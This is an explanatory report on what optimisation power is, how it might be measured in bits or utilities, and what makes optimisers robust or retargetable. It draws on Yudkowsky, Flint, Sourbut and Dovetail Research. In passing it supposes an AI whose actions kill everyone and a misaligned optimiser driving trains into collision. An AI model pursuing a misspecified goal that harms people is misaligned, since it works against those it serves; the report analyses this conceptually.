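# What makes an optimisation process powerful, and whether human-level deliberation can be written as a program

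## What optimisation and deliberation mean here

An optimisation process is any process, with or without a mind, that reliably brings about outcomes that rank high in some ordering and that chance would almost never produce. Natural selection and human thought are the standard examples. Writers on artificial intelligence use the term to compare a breeding population with a team of engineers, because both produce working designs where random arrangements of the same materials would be useless. People owe much of their strength as optimisers to deliberation, which means thinking through several options before acting. A further question is whether a computer program could deliberate in this way.

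A car is a very improbable arrangement of atoms. *Optimization* (Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2008) considers all the ways to arrange the very roughly $10^{29}$ atoms in a Toyota Corolla, hardly any of which would make a car. Someone who drew one arrangement at random every Planck interval (about the shortest span of time to which physicists give a meaning) would wait many ages of the universe to get even a wagon on wheels. Even among vehicles that run, most would suit a driver worse than the Corolla does. For example, the parts of the air conditioner alone can be rearranged in thousands of ways, and nearly all of them would leave the Corolla without working air conditioning.

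Together, these arrangements form a search space, the set of all designs, plans or outcomes that a process could reach. A chess player, for instance, searches among the legal moves, few of which win. The driver's ranking of the arrangements, with scrap at the bottom and cars faster and safer than the Corolla near the top, is a preference ordering. Toyota's designers are an optimisation process because they hit a tiny region of the space that ranks high in that ordering. A small fraction of the arrangements are better cars, so the Corolla is optimised but not optimal. Hitting such a small region is improbable for a random draw, and Yudkowsky expressed that improbability as a number of bits, but a car is the expected result when designers are at work.

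Drivers can tell an engineer what they want, but natural selection has no wants, so an observer has to ascribe an ordering to it. Roughly, variants that leave more copies of themselves rank higher. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay objected that, with enough freedom in choosing the preferences, one can describe any behaviour as optimisation, even a stone lying still. Yudkowsky answered that an ascribed ordering is justified only if it helps predict events in advance. Somebody playing against Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer of the 1990s, could predict that it would win without knowing its moves or the final position, whereas predicting the end of a billiards shot requires following the collisions. Some systems have no such ordering. If gene variant A displaces B, B displaces C, and C displaces A, the population cycles through the variants and they cannot be ranked. The definition remains somewhat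 loose, since what helps one observer to predict may not help another, but observers who disagree can at least compare their forecasts.

### Three cases behind the notion

In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), Yudkowsky described how he came to the general idea. In 2002 he was writing about how natural selection had produced human intelligence, and he saw the two as opposites because natural selection is blind and has to try everything in reality, whereas a person can look ahead and try things in the imagination. With only these two cases, he had a contrast but no general idea. The third case came from a science-fiction story he never finished, whose plot depended on a physical effect that constrained the future without thinking or evolving.

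Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* describes a version of this effect, the Outcome Pump. It is an imaginary wish-granting device with a tiny time machine that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. If the user specifies that a coin lands heads and then tosses it, the only history left to observe is one in which it lands heads. The user can also enter a graded score, so that a reset is less likely when the outcome scores better. In Yudkowsky's example, a man in a wheelchair wants his mother out of a burning building and enters her distance from the building's centre as the score. The gas main explodes and throws her body far from the centre. The device has no beliefs, plans or understanding of mothers, but it produces a very improbable outcome that ranks high in the ordering it was given.

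The Pump shows that a process can meet the definition without a mind, even one that people merely attribute to it. Because the Pump is fictional, it proves nothing about what exists. Yudkowsky compared it with human intelligence and natural selection to arrive at the idea of a process that "squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible". He must have had this idea some years before he told the story, because *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), his proposal for what a benevolent AI should aim at, already says that "Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be a more accurate name than "Artificial Intelligence".

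Yudkowsky preferred "optimization process" to "intelligence" partly because many definitions of intelligence refer to achieving goals, and he thought the word "goal" suggests an agent that wants things. People then argue about whether the agent has the wisdom to choose between its goals or the free will to pursue them, and those arguments don't apply to the Outcome Pump. He also gave a practical reason in *Optimization*. If an AI carries out a sequence of actions that kills everyone, a critic who considers it mechanical and therefore "not really intelligent" may even be right, but will still be dead. An AI with only a weak ability to steer events can do little harm or good, however one classifies its inner life. He therefore held that "powerful optimization process" is both necessary and sufficient for the question of what an AI could do to the world.

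Yudkowsky also preferred "process" to "optimizer" because the thing doing the optimising often has no clear boundary. A single crew of engineers, for example, could not produce a nuclear power plant without an economy and a history of science behind them. But the word "process" can also suggest that a mind is entirely an optimisation process. When a reader objected that his own mind was not one, Yudkowsky conceded that much of what goes on in a mind is not optimisation, and that humans in particular are a patchwork.

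### Object level and meta level

In *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, Yudkowsky uses a cat to distinguish an optimisation process from its products, since the two are easy to confuse. The essay appears in the book that collects his debate with the economist Robin Hanson about the speed of AI progress. Cats, like butterflies and dinosaurs, belong to the object level, which consists of the things being optimised. Mutation, sexual recombination and selection belong to the meta level, the procedure that does the optimising. The mathematics of selection is not easy, but a biologist can describe the procedure in a few lines, which nobody could do for the anatomy of a cat. A simple meta level can therefore produce a far more complicated object level, given enough time.

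A thing's level depends on the process under discussion. The human brain is an object-level product of natural selection, and it is also the procedure that designs Toyota Corollas. Products rarely change the procedure that produced them. Sexual recombination is one of the few biological examples. It evolved as a feature of organisms and then changed how their descendants evolved.

### Deliberation

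Optimisation is defined by its results, and deliberation is one way of getting them, so a process can optimise strongly without deliberating. *Breaking Down Goal-Directed Behaviour* (2022), the first in a series of essays on goal-directed systems by the AI researcher Oliver Sourbut, gives the most useful account for this report. It divides a decision into three steps: a system generates candidate proposals, promotes some and demotes others by some criterion, and turns the outcome into action. Sourbut calls a system a reaction if it only ever has one candidate, because there is nothing to promote or demote.

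Sourbut's *Deliberation Everywhere* gives a thermostat and a Venus flytrap as examples of systems that react. The thermostat doesn't compare heating with not heating, nor does the flytrap compare closing with staying open. Sourbut puts a single step of gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, in the same class. In gradient descent, the computer works out which way to nudge the network's adjustable numbers so that its error falls fastest, nudges them, and repeats. Each step has exactly one proposal, so there are no alternatives to compare.

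An ant colony looking for food does better than it would by following a single proposed path. The paths its workers take are the candidates, their estimates of the food they find are the evaluation, and the scent trails they lay draw other ants to the better paths. No individual ant has to compare paths. A parliament voting on a motion has at least two candidates, passing the motion or rejecting it, which members evaluate in debate and choose between by voting.

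Deliberators don't always outperform reactors. Sourbut counts natural selection as a deliberator because mutation supplies many variants and survival selects among them. Yet gradient descent, a reactor, can match its results under the right conditions with far fewer resources, because its proposals are better. Random mutation mostly produces changes for the worse, whereas the gradient is such a good guide that one proposal per step is enough.

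Deliberation here means producing several candidate thoughts or actions, evaluating them and choosing among them before acting. This is what people do when they deliberate, and it is the sense that matters for the question about programs. A woman whose train is cancelled thinks of taking the bus, taking a taxi or staying at home. She pictures the bus queue and the taxi fare, remembers that her meeting could be a phone call, and stays in, having rejected two options without trying either. This narrower definition excludes natural selection, which evaluates an organism by letting it live or die, so evaluation and action are the same event. Counting that as deliberation would stretch the ordinary word a long way. A parliament does deliberate by this definition, and the ant colony is a borderline case because its scouts have to walk the paths before the colony can settle on one.

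The definition is also wider than Aristotle's. He held that deliberation is about means, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* notes, but the woman at the station was deliberating about an end when she asked whether she needed to be at the meeting at all. People can apply the same procedure to nearly any subject, including their own aims, and this is much of what makes human deliberation hard to reproduce.

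### Programs, and four questions about them

An algorithm is a finite list of exact instructions that leads to a result in a finite number of steps. For example, you can find the tallest person in a queue by noting the first person's height, then checking each of the others in turn and replacing the noted height whenever someone is taller. By definition, following the instructions requires no judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) includes among its criteria for such a method that a human being could in principle carry it out with paper and pencil, and that it requires "no insight, intuition, or ingenuity". Thousands of people did calculations of this sort for a living, under the job title "computer", before electronic machines replaced them.

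A program is a list of instructions in a language that a machine can follow. The machine keeps the list in its memory, and a control mechanism reads the instructions and carries them out, which is why the same machine can do accounts and play chess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* reports a view that software has two sides, a language that expresses the algorithm and the circuits that execute it. The programmer can mostly ignore the circuits.

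Even if deliberation takes insight, a program might still be able to deliberate. Its instructions must demand no insight from whoever carries out each step, but that leaves open what a great many steps can achieve together. A clerk who knew nothing about chess could follow Deep Blue's instructions by hand and, after an extremely long time, play a very strong move.

So can deliberation be written as a program? People who argue about this are often arguing about different claims, of which there are at least four:

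1. Some program would produce human deliberation, whether or not anybody ever finds it.
2. People can specify such a program without knowing how deliberation works.
3. People can write the program out from an understanding of the steps of deliberation.
4. People can write a training program that produces deliberation.

The claim that some program exists is the weakest, because success by any of the other routes would establish it. Yudkowsky largely assumes this claim in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, where he writes that a finite message could describe every judgment a given person would make, though he adds that finite does not mean small. Even if he is right that such a message exists, it doesn't follow that anyone has a way to find it.

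A person could specify a program without understanding it, much as a scribe can copy a book in a language he can't read. Somebody might record the state of a brain in full detail and have a computer work out what its cells do next, with no theory of why those cells amount to thinking. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* describes a hypothetical complete readout of a person's brain-state, but only as information for an AI that already exists. Such a readout is data, and would need rules for how the state changes to become a program.

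Most people take "programming" deliberation to mean understanding its steps and writing them out. The wish in the burning building shows how an attempt can go wrong. The user forbids explosions, and his mother falls from a window and breaks her neck; he forbids falls, and something else happens. With each patch he records one more verdict, and the list grows towards a table with an entry for every possible course of events. Chess programmers avoid such a table by writing a procedure that works out the move in each position, but to write a procedure for judgment in general, one would have to know what the procedure is. In 2004 Yudkowsky estimated that ordinary programming would be "a thousand lightyears beyond hopeless" for writing a program to work out what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. That is much harder than choosing between a bus and a taxi, so his estimate does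 not apply to every kind of deliberation.

With a training program, people write the meta level and leave the object level to the computer. This can overlap with writing out the steps by hand. Sourbut points out that in many systems that learn by trial and error, the designers fix the available actions and the rule for choosing among them, and the machine learns only how to score the options. People have then written the deliberative structure themselves and left only the judgment within it to be learned. In a purer case, the structure would also emerge from training. In 2022, Sourbut thought it unclear whether any artificial system had got that far.

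Some of the four claims can be true while others are false. Natural selection produced brains that deliberate without any understanding of how they work, so a working system doesn't prove that anyone understands the steps. A successful training run might also leave its programmers without that understanding. Showing that nobody can write down the rules of everyday judgment would refute the claim about understanding the steps, but not the claims about copying and training.

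## Measuring optimisation power in bits

Toyota's designers hit a tiny region of a search space, and the size of that region gives a way to measure how strongly they optimised. Yudkowsky sketched the calculation in *Optimization* and developed it in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). It needs a preference ordering over the outcomes and a base measure, the weights that say how likely each outcome would be without optimisation. It has four steps:

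1. Rank the outcomes from worst to best.
2. Add up the base measure of every outcome at least as good as the one reached, including that one.
3. Divide by the base measure of all the outcomes together.
4. Take minus the logarithm to base 2.

In symbols, if $p(y)$ is the weight of outcome $y$ and $y \succeq x$ means that $y$ is at least as good as $x$, the optimisation power of reaching $x$ is

$$\mathrm{OP}(x) = -\log_2 \frac{\sum_{y \succeq x} p(y)}{\sum_{y} p(y)}$$

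Suppose a raffle has eight tickets, each for a different prize, and a man who can see into the drum takes the ticket for the second-best prize. Two of the eight tickets, or a quarter, would have done at least as well for him, so he scores $-\log_2 \tfrac{1}{4} = 2$ bits. The best prize would have scored 3 bits, the fourth-best 1, and the worst 0, because every ticket is at least as good as the worst one.

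Now suppose the organiser puts in three tickets for each of the two best prizes and one for each of the other six. Six of the twelve tickets now win the second-best prize or better. If the man takes the second-best prize again, he scores only 1 bit, because a random draw would do as well half the time.

Each extra bit halves the target, so 20 bits mean a target of about one in a million. Yudkowsky used logarithms because the odds involved are usually enormous. A trillion is only about 40 bits, and someone shuffling the letters of a book would need far more than a trillion tries to get a play as good as Shakespeare's. Logarithms also let scores add. If the man wins a prize in the top quarter of one raffle and the top eighth of another, a blind player would match him in both one time in 32, which is 2 + 3 = 5 bits. The scores add exactly only if matching him means matching him in each raffle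 separately. If a better prize in one raffle can make up for a worse prize in the other, more combinations count as matching his, and the joint score is lower.

Physicists use similar arithmetic for entropy, which is roughly a count of the arrangements a system could be in. Yudkowsky argues that optimisation is possible even though total entropy cannot fall under the second law of thermodynamics, because the disorder can be moved to places people don't care about. His example is a switch that saves the world in one position and destroys it in the other, when nobody knows how it is set. Forcing it to the good position removes one bit of uncertainty, which must go somewhere else, such as into a photon of waste heat. This is an improvement by people's preference ordering because they care about the switch and not about the photon. It would not be possible if they cared equally about every photon,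 since there would be nowhere to put the disorder.

### Working out what a process prefers

The formula takes the preference ordering as given, so the objection about the motionless stone applies to it too. Any exact sequence of thirty coin tosses has about a one in a billion chance of occurring, so by this formula a mind that wanted the sequence you happened to get would have exerted 30 bits of optimisation power.

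Yudkowsky's answer was that an ascribed ordering has to help with prediction. He made this more exact with minimum message length, a version of Occam's razor in which the best account of some data is the one that gives the shortest message conveying both the account and the data. You can send the thirty tosses as they are in 30 bits. If you attribute them to a mind, you need the same 30 bits to state which sequence it wanted, plus more to state that the mind exists. This makes the message longer, so the mind doesn't explain the tosses.

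If you release a homing pigeon from a hundred fields, you could describe where it lands by listing a hundred places, or by giving the position of its loft once and saying that it goes home. The second description is much shorter, and it also applies to the next release.

A shorter message isn't quite enough to justify saying that something has wants. If a coin always lands heads, "it wants to land heads" shortens the message, but so does "it always lands heads". The pigeon is more like Deep Blue because it still gets home when wind and hawks change its route unpredictably. Yudkowsky accepted that a mind able to follow the workings of a human brain as if it were a machine might not need to mention what the human wants.

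An observer needs some of the evidence to infer that an optimiser exists, some to infer its preferences and some to estimate its power. Only the predictions left over after that count in favour of the hypothesis that there is an optimiser. An observer can also recognise optimisation without knowing its purpose. Yudkowsky's example is alien machinery with flexible superconducting cables, which would be remarkably good at carrying electricity whatever the aliens used it for.

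A high score is evidence for an optimiser, but the bits alone don't determine how strong that evidence is. A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* gave a counterexample. Suppose that any optimiser in the area would exert at least 100 bits. A 10-bit result is then evidence against an optimiser, even though chance does that well only once in 1,024 tries. Similarly, someone who suspects that a grandmaster is secretly choosing a club player's moves should be reassured if the moves are only fairly good. The objection is right, because judging the evidence requires the probability of the result both with and without an optimiser, and the formula supplies only part of that comparison.

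### Trials, effort and solved games

A burglar who opens a safe by trying every eight-digit code from 00000000 upwards scores about 27 bits, because he has hit a target of one in a hundred million. A burglar who listens to the lock and opens it in a minute gets the same score. A reader of *Optimization* objected that the formula has no term for trials, time or resources, so the best algorithm would usually be exhaustive search.

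In a 2012 discussion, *How to measure optimisation power*, one participant replied that the measure already accounts implicitly for the resources a process uses, because an AI that spends all its time calculating changes nothing and so reaches a poor outcome. This works when there is a deadline. If the police arrive within the hour, the burglar who tries every code probably goes to prison. But the measure doesn't distinguish between two burglars who both get away, even if one used more resources. Yudkowsky instead treated efficiency as a further requirement and divided the bits by the resources used.

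The measure also leaves out physical effort. There are about 17 trillion ways to place ten identical heavy rocks in a wall with ten rows of ten cubby-holes. Filling the top row therefore scores 44 bits, and so does filling the bottom row, even though lifting the rocks to the top row takes more work.

The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong made a broader complaint in 2012. The formula scores what a system achieves in its actual position, so a foolish king outscores a brilliant peasant. Armstrong accepted this, since one may want to know how powerful something really is. He was more troubled that a system can score lower because its goal is more ambitious. A system that wants to write a brilliant sonnet may outscore an identical one that wants to write a brilliant sonnet while living in the Andromeda galaxy, because the second may never come near its goal. Yet the second is plausibly more dangerous.

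Shortly before Yudkowsky's essay, researchers had produced a program that provably plays draughts correctly from the opening position. A reader argued that, by Yudkowsky's reasoning, playing draughts must now require no optimisation power, because the program does it as mechanically as water runs downhill. Another reader answered that it would be very odd if a problem stopped being an optimisation problem once somebody had solved it. The formula supports the second reader, because random legal moves are just as unlikely to achieve the program's results as they were before anyone solved the game.

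I think the program seems to be doing little because people are judging what Yudkowsky called impressiveness, which is different from optimisation power. Deep Blue's programmers did their work once and might not be impressed by its hundredth win, but Deep Blue had to find good moves in every game. People also tend to give no credit for solutions that are obvious to them, even if a chimpanzee would find them hard. Yudkowsky thought this was one reason people said that AI had made no progress, since they were measuring machines from the level of human common sense upwards and the machines of 2008 were below it.

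### Where the base measure comes from

If every outcome on a finite list gets the same weight, the score depends on how somebody wrote the list. If a driving test has two outcomes, pass and fail, a pass scores 1 bit. If the examiner's form lists fifteen ways to fail, a pass is one outcome in sixteen and scores 4 bits for the same driving. Similarly, a program that has to print a whole number, the smaller the better, will print 0. This scores about 33 bits with a ten-digit printer and about 66 with a twenty-digit printer.

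Using probabilities solves the problem with the examiner's form. If an untrained driver would pass one time in a thousand, a pass scores about 10 bits however finely the form divides the failures. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of attempts to improve on the formula, therefore uses a default distribution as its base measure. This is the distribution of outcomes one would expect if the agent did nothing or took some standard action.

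The difficulty is then choosing the default. Someone who knows exactly how an optimiser works will expect it to succeed, so they won't find the result improbable. The usual reply is that the default has to leave the optimiser out. But that requires already knowing which part of the world is the optimiser, so the formula can't be used to find optimisers. Armstrong also pointed out that a complete description of an outcome includes whether the optimiser exists, so no world with the optimiser is identical to one without it. Comparing them requires choosing which details to ignore.

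One commenter on the 2023 review imagined two buttons side by side, one that brings about the best possible world and one that delivers a taco. The buttons are equally easy to press, but their scores differ enormously. The commenter also noted that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. A good default would reflect this, but working out how likely a taco is in each place is most of the work of measuring how hard it is to get one. The formula can still be useful, but a number of bits has no meaning until somebody states the default, and two scores are comparable only if their defaults are. Yudkowsky expected exact calculation to be impossible for most real problems, and offered the measure as an ideal to approximate.

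### Counting how much better an outcome is

Suppose the man in the raffle with one ticket per prize can choose between the second-best prize for certain and a coin toss between the best and the fourth-best. The certain prize scores 2 bits, and so does the toss on average, since it scores either 3 bits or 1. Most people would toss the coin if the best prize were a car and the second-best a tin of biscuits, but most would take the second-best if it were a nearly identical car. The ranking is the same in both cases, so no measure calculated from the ranking alone can distinguish them.

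Armstrong showed that treating the gambles themselves as outcomes doesn't avoid the problem. A guarantee of the best prize is a single point in the space of all possible mixtures of the eight prizes, so its share of that space is zero and its score is infinite.

*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) raises another problem: when to measure a process that keeps changing the world. A garden may be splendid in June and dead in August, and one can't average its ranks, since "third best" is not a quantity. One could convert the ranks into bits and add those up over the summer, but the gardener would then be maximising a sum of numerical rewards rather than relying on the ordering alone.

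The obvious remedy is a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number so that the agent prefers the gamble with the higher average. These numbers have no natural zero or unit, like temperatures in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Doubling them all, or adding ten to each, describes the same preferences, so a sound measure of optimisation should stay the same after either change.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries measuring each utility from that of the worst outcome, $w$. It then asks what share of the default expected utility comes from outcomes at least as good as the one reached:

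$$\mathrm{OP}_u(x) = -\log_2 \frac{\sum_{u(y) \ge u(x)} p(y)\,(u(y)-u(w))}{\sum_{y} p(y)\,(u(y)-u(w))}$$

This formula passes the test of units, but its scores can depend on outcomes that never happen. With three equally likely outcomes of utility 0, 5 and 10, reaching the best scores $-\log_2 \tfrac{10}{15}$, about 0.58 bits. Adding an imaginary catastrophe with utility −1,000 and no chance of occurring raises the score to 1.58 bits. As the catastrophe gets worse, the score approaches Yudkowsky's original one, and the differences in utility between the three possible outcomes cease to matter. The review incorrectly describes this effect as pushing the score arbitrarily low. The formula also gives the second-best of three outcomes zero bits whatever its utility, because the worst outcome adds nothing to either sum. That is awkward, since the review introduces utilities so that a second-best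 outcome scores more when it is nearly as good as the best.

John Wentworth, another AI researcher, measures optimisation in bits using description length. An efficient code gives short descriptions to probable things and long ones to improbable things, as Morse code gives "e" a single dot. Any utility function over finitely many outcomes can be turned into a probability distribution, with $P(x)$ proportional to $2^{u(x)}$. In an efficient code for that distribution, high-utility outcomes have short descriptions, and maximising expected utility is the same as minimising the expected length of the description. If someone wants a house, the code based on their utility function uses fewer bits to describe a world with a finished house than one with a pile of timber.

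The equivalence is exact, but it does not supply the missing measure because, as the review points out, the number of bits by which one action beats another is just the difference in their expected utilities. If a house has 3 more units of utility than the timber, building it saves 3 bits. Doubling all the utilities leaves the owner's preferences unchanged but increases the saving to 6 bits.

### Six conditions and what they leave

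By August 2023 the same project had turned its wishes into formal conditions. Let $p$ be the default distribution over a finite set of outcomes, $p_a$ the distribution if the agent takes action $a$, and $\mathbb{E}_{p_a}(u)$ the expected utility under $p_a$. The measure $\mathrm{OP}(p, p_a, u)$ should satisfy:

- **Continuity:** small changes in $p$, $p_a$ or $u$ make only small changes in the score.
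- **Invariance under scaling:** $\mathrm{OP}(p, p_a, \alpha u) = \mathrm{OP}(p, p_a, u)$ for every $\alpha > 0$.
- **Invariance under translation:** $\mathrm{OP}(p, p_a, u + \beta) = \mathrm{OP}(p, p_a, u)$ for every real $\beta$.
- **Zero for no gain:** $\mathrm{OP}(p, p_a, u) = 0$ whenever $\mathbb{E}_{p_a}(u) = \mathbb{E}_p(u)$.
- **Strict monotonicity:** $\mathrm{OP}(p, p_a, u) > \mathrm{OP}(p, p_b, u)$ whenever $\mathbb{E}_{p_a}(u) > \mathbb{E}_{p_b}(u)$.
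- **Convex-linearity:** $\mathrm{OP}(p, \lambda p_a + (1-\lambda)p_b, u) = \lambda\,\mathrm{OP}(p, p_a, u) + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{OP}(p, p_b, u)$ for every $\lambda$ between 0 and 1.

There was also an informal wish that the measure be interesting, meaning that it should reveal something expected utility does not. This is where the conflict arises. By convex-linearity, the score of an action is the average of the scores of its possible outcomes, so those scores behave like a utility function. By monotonicity, they rank every gamble as $u$ does. A theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern then implies that they can differ from $u$ only in unit and zero point, and the no-gain condition settles the zero point. What remains is

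$$\mathrm{OP}(p, p_a, u) = c\,\bigl(\mathbb{E}_{p_a}(u) - \mathbb{E}_p(u)\bigr)$$

where $c$ is positive and halves whenever all the utilities double. One could, for instance, divide by the difference in utility between two chosen outcomes. The six conditions are therefore compatible with each other, but together they give back the gain in expected utility in some unit. A subtle choice of $c$ might still turn out to be interesting, so the result narrows the search without quite ending it.

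Yudkowsky's measure, averaged over an action's outcomes, meets both invariance conditions and convex-linearity but fails the other three. If three equally likely outcomes have utilities 0, 3 and 4, an action that guarantees the middle one scores 0.58 bits with an expected utility of 3, while a coin toss between the worst and the best scores 0.79 bits with an expected utility of only 2. Doing nothing also scores above zero, since a blind draw from the eight-ticket drum averages about 1.1 bits. And if a worse outcome improves until it ties with the one reached, the score drops abruptly because that outcome now counts as "at least as good". It is fair to object that three of these conditions concern utilities, which Yudkowsky never claimed to use, but the objection doesn't settle the choice between the car and the biscuits.

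Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on the theory of agents, suggested giving up convex-linearity. His idea was to credit an action with the least disturbance of the default that would produce a result at least as good:

$$\mathrm{OP}^{+}(p, p_a, u) = \min_{p' \succeq p_a} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, p')$$

Here $p'$ ranges over all distributions with at least the expected utility of $p_a$, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, p') = \sum_x p(x) \log_2 \tfrac{p(x)}{p'(x)}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. If a tutor raises a pupil's chance of passing from 50 to 75 per cent, the score is about 0.21 bits. Rearranging the pupil's bookshelves as well would not raise the score, because it counts only the smallest disturbance that gives the same chance of passing. For actions that make things worse, the proposal subtracts the smallest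 disturbance needed to get back to a result as good as the default.

This version satisfies the other five conditions. Oddly, though, with the divergence taken in this direction, a guaranteed pass scores infinitely many bits, because failure was possible under the default distribution but is impossible under the new one. With the divergence taken in the other direction, a guaranteed pass scores 1 bit, as it does in Yudkowsky's formula. Giving up convex-linearity also means that the score must be computed from the whole distribution of results, rather than by scoring each result separately and averaging.

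### Optimising power as a dial

Some more recent work treats power as an input instead of measuring it. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, define an optimiser as a rule that takes a starting distribution $p$, a value function $g$ and a power $k \ge 0$, and returns a new distribution. At $k = 0$ the distribution does not change. As $k$ increases, the expected value of $g$ never falls. As $k$ goes to infinity, nearly all the probability moves to outcomes whose value is close to the highest available, and the expected value approaches that maximum.

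The last two requirements are equivalent when values are bounded, but not otherwise. If value has no upper limit, an optimiser could keep raising the expected value by putting a tiny probability on ever more valuable outcomes, while leaving almost all the probability on worthless ones.

The main example, the Boltzmann optimiser, multiplies the probability of each outcome by $e^{k g(x)}$ and rescales so that the total is 1. With two equally likely outcomes worth 0 and 1, the better one has a probability of 73 per cent at $k = 1$ and 99.995 per cent at $k = 10$. Rescaling the values to 0 and 10 gives 99.995 per cent at $k = 1$, so $k$ has the same problem with units as Wentworth's bits. Another optimiser that fits the definition selects a best outcome at any $k$ above zero, so equal values of $k$ in two optimisers need not mean equal strength.

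The definition helps show what happens as a given optimiser gets stronger. Cross and colleagues describe a railway junction with four possible settings of the points, one of which makes two trains collide. An agent values the other three settings exactly as people do but wrongly ranks the collision highest. If all four settings are initially equally likely, the Boltzmann formula gives the collision a probability of about 31 per cent at $k = 1$, 70 per cent at $k = 10$ and over 99.99 per cent at $k = 100$. This calculation does not require knowing how many bits each value of $k$ represents.

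The paper is by members of Dovetail Research, a group that studies the mathematics of agents. On its page *Defining optimization*, the group lists a formal definition of optimisation among its core research problems. It warns that even a correct definition might not let anyone determine in practice whether a particular system is optimising, so it is also looking for workable approximations.

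## What separates a powerful optimiser from a weak one

A score in bits measures how small a target a process hit on one occasion. It doesn't measure whether the process would still have succeeded if something had gone wrong, whether it could hit other targets, or what resources it used. A ball rolls to the bottom of a valley, a tree grows to its full height, a beaver dams a stream, and a robot carries a vase to a shelf. All four end in states that chance alone would seldom produce, but they differ greatly in power, and writers on optimisation have proposed several criteria to explain the difference.

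### Robustness

Recovery from disturbance is central to the definition of an optimising system that the AI researcher Alex Flint gives in *The ground of optimization* (2020). Such a system moves towards a small set of target states from anywhere in a much larger set, called its basin of attraction, and it keeps moving towards the same target set when something disturbs it on the way. A building site qualifies if the builders, their food and the bricks are counted as a single system, because the builders will rebuild a wall if a vandal knocks it down. Moving billiard balls don't qualify, because nudging one changes where they come to rest.

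Flint's clearest example is a short program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent. It minimises $(x^2-2)^2$, whose slope is $4x(x^2-2)$, by subtracting a thousandth of the slope from its current estimate at each step. If it starts at 1, the slope is −4, so the next estimate is 1.004, and the estimates climb towards 1.41421356. If someone overwrites the estimate with 3 while the program is running, the slope becomes 84, so the next estimate is 2.916, and the estimates fall back to the same answer. Most software can't recover like this. Overwriting a number that a web server is using would probably crash the server or produce the wrong page.

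The program reaches 1.414 from fewer starting estimates than Flint claimed when he wrote that it could start at any number the computer can store. From −1, it settles on −1.414, the other square root of two. From 0, the slope is zero, so the program stops at once and reports 0. From 100, each step overshoots by more than the last, and the estimates grow until the program fails. These cases are consistent with the definition, because Flint holds that every basin has an edge, and he says that a system dies when a disturbance pushes it over that edge.

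Flint measures a system's robustness by how many kinds of disturbance it can absorb and how large they can be. A ball rolling down a slope recovers from a push in any direction, but it will not roll if someone turns it into a cube, and a fence across the slope will stop it. A robot whose task is to get the ball to the bottom could lift it over the fence. A beaver will mend a breach in its dam. A tree survives the loss of its leaves or a branch, and can sprout a new trunk if someone cuts it off at the base. Flint thought no machine of the time could recover from comparable damage.

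Adding the robot also creates new weaknesses. One flipped bit in the wrong memory cell could disable it, whereas hardly any microscopic change would stop a ball from rolling. The robot and ball together are therefore more robust to fences than the ball alone, but less robust to tiny faults. Which is more robust overall depends on how much weight we give each kind of disturbance.

A process can also score highly in bits without being robust. A beginner who hits a hole-in-one has hit a very small target, so the result scores highly by Yudkowsky's formula. But there was no optimising system by Flint's definition, because nothing would have brought the ball back on course if a gust of wind had disturbed it.

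### Engines and targets

Flint's second scale, duality, is how far one can separate the part of a system that does the optimising from the part it works on. The robot and the vase separate easily, as do the beaver and the dam, but the tree does not. Natural selection is not the tree's optimising part, because it produced the seed but does not drive the growth of this particular tree. DNA is a better candidate, but every cell has its own copy, and a strand of DNA does nothing without the rest of the cell and the roots and leaves that supply it.

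A strong optimiser can therefore lack an identifiable engine, so duality does not measure strength. Duality does affect where a system is vulnerable. For example, removing the beaver would do more to stop a dam from being built than removing the sticks.

Retargetability, the third scale, is how easily a microscopic change can give the system a different target without making it a weaker optimiser. Changing a few memory cells could make the robot carry the vase to another shelf. No such change would make the ball roll to another place, because that would require reshaping the valley. Flint puts the tree in between, because giving it leaves of a different shape would mean editing the DNA in all its cells. A beaver will build a dam on a different stream, but nobody knows of a small change to its brain that would make it build a beehive.

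To redirect a system towards a different outcome, a change has to come before the point at which the system selects its action. For example, you can make a thermostat heat a room to a higher temperature by turning up the dial, or by tampering with its sensor so that it reads too low. Tampering with the heater only makes the thermostat worse at reaching the original temperature.

Retargetability makes a system useful because people can give it their own goals, but it also makes some accidents much worse. In Flint's example, a fault reverses a sign in the robot's code, so the robot carries the ball to the highest point it can find. The robot would still overcome obstacles as well as before.

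### Bottle caps, livers and black holes

Flint wanted his definition to handle two hard cases from Daniel Filan, another AI researcher. Filan worried that programmers might train a controller without realising that it did some optimising of its own, and he wanted a test they could apply to the code before running it. His cases were meant to challenge definitions under which a system optimises for something if there would be much less of it without the system, or if the system behaved at random.

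A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it seems wrong to say that it optimises for this, since somebody else optimised the cap. A man's liver raises his bank balance, since he would earn nothing if it failed, but nobody would call it an optimiser of his income. Filan accepted that Yudkowsky's definition excludes the cap, because "a rigid object of this shape" is a shorter description than one that gives it a purpose. The liver is harder to exclude that way because its workings take so long to describe.

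Flint's definition excludes the bottle cap because the states from which the water stays in the bottle are the same as the states in which it ends up, so the target set is no smaller than the basin. The cap also doesn't bring back any water that gets out. On the liver, Flint replied that the man and the economy around him form an optimising system, but that one can't generally ask whether a particular part of such a system does the optimising. He compared this to asking whether a planet or its star is "doing the orbiting".

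This reply doesn't quite answer Filan, who accepted that the liver optimises some things, such as blood chemistry, and objected only to including income. A reader of Filan's cases pointed out that the liver senses blood but not bank accounts. This difference matters under Flint's own test, because the liver corrects a disturbance to the blood by clearing toxins that build up, but carries on as before if a thief empties the bank account.

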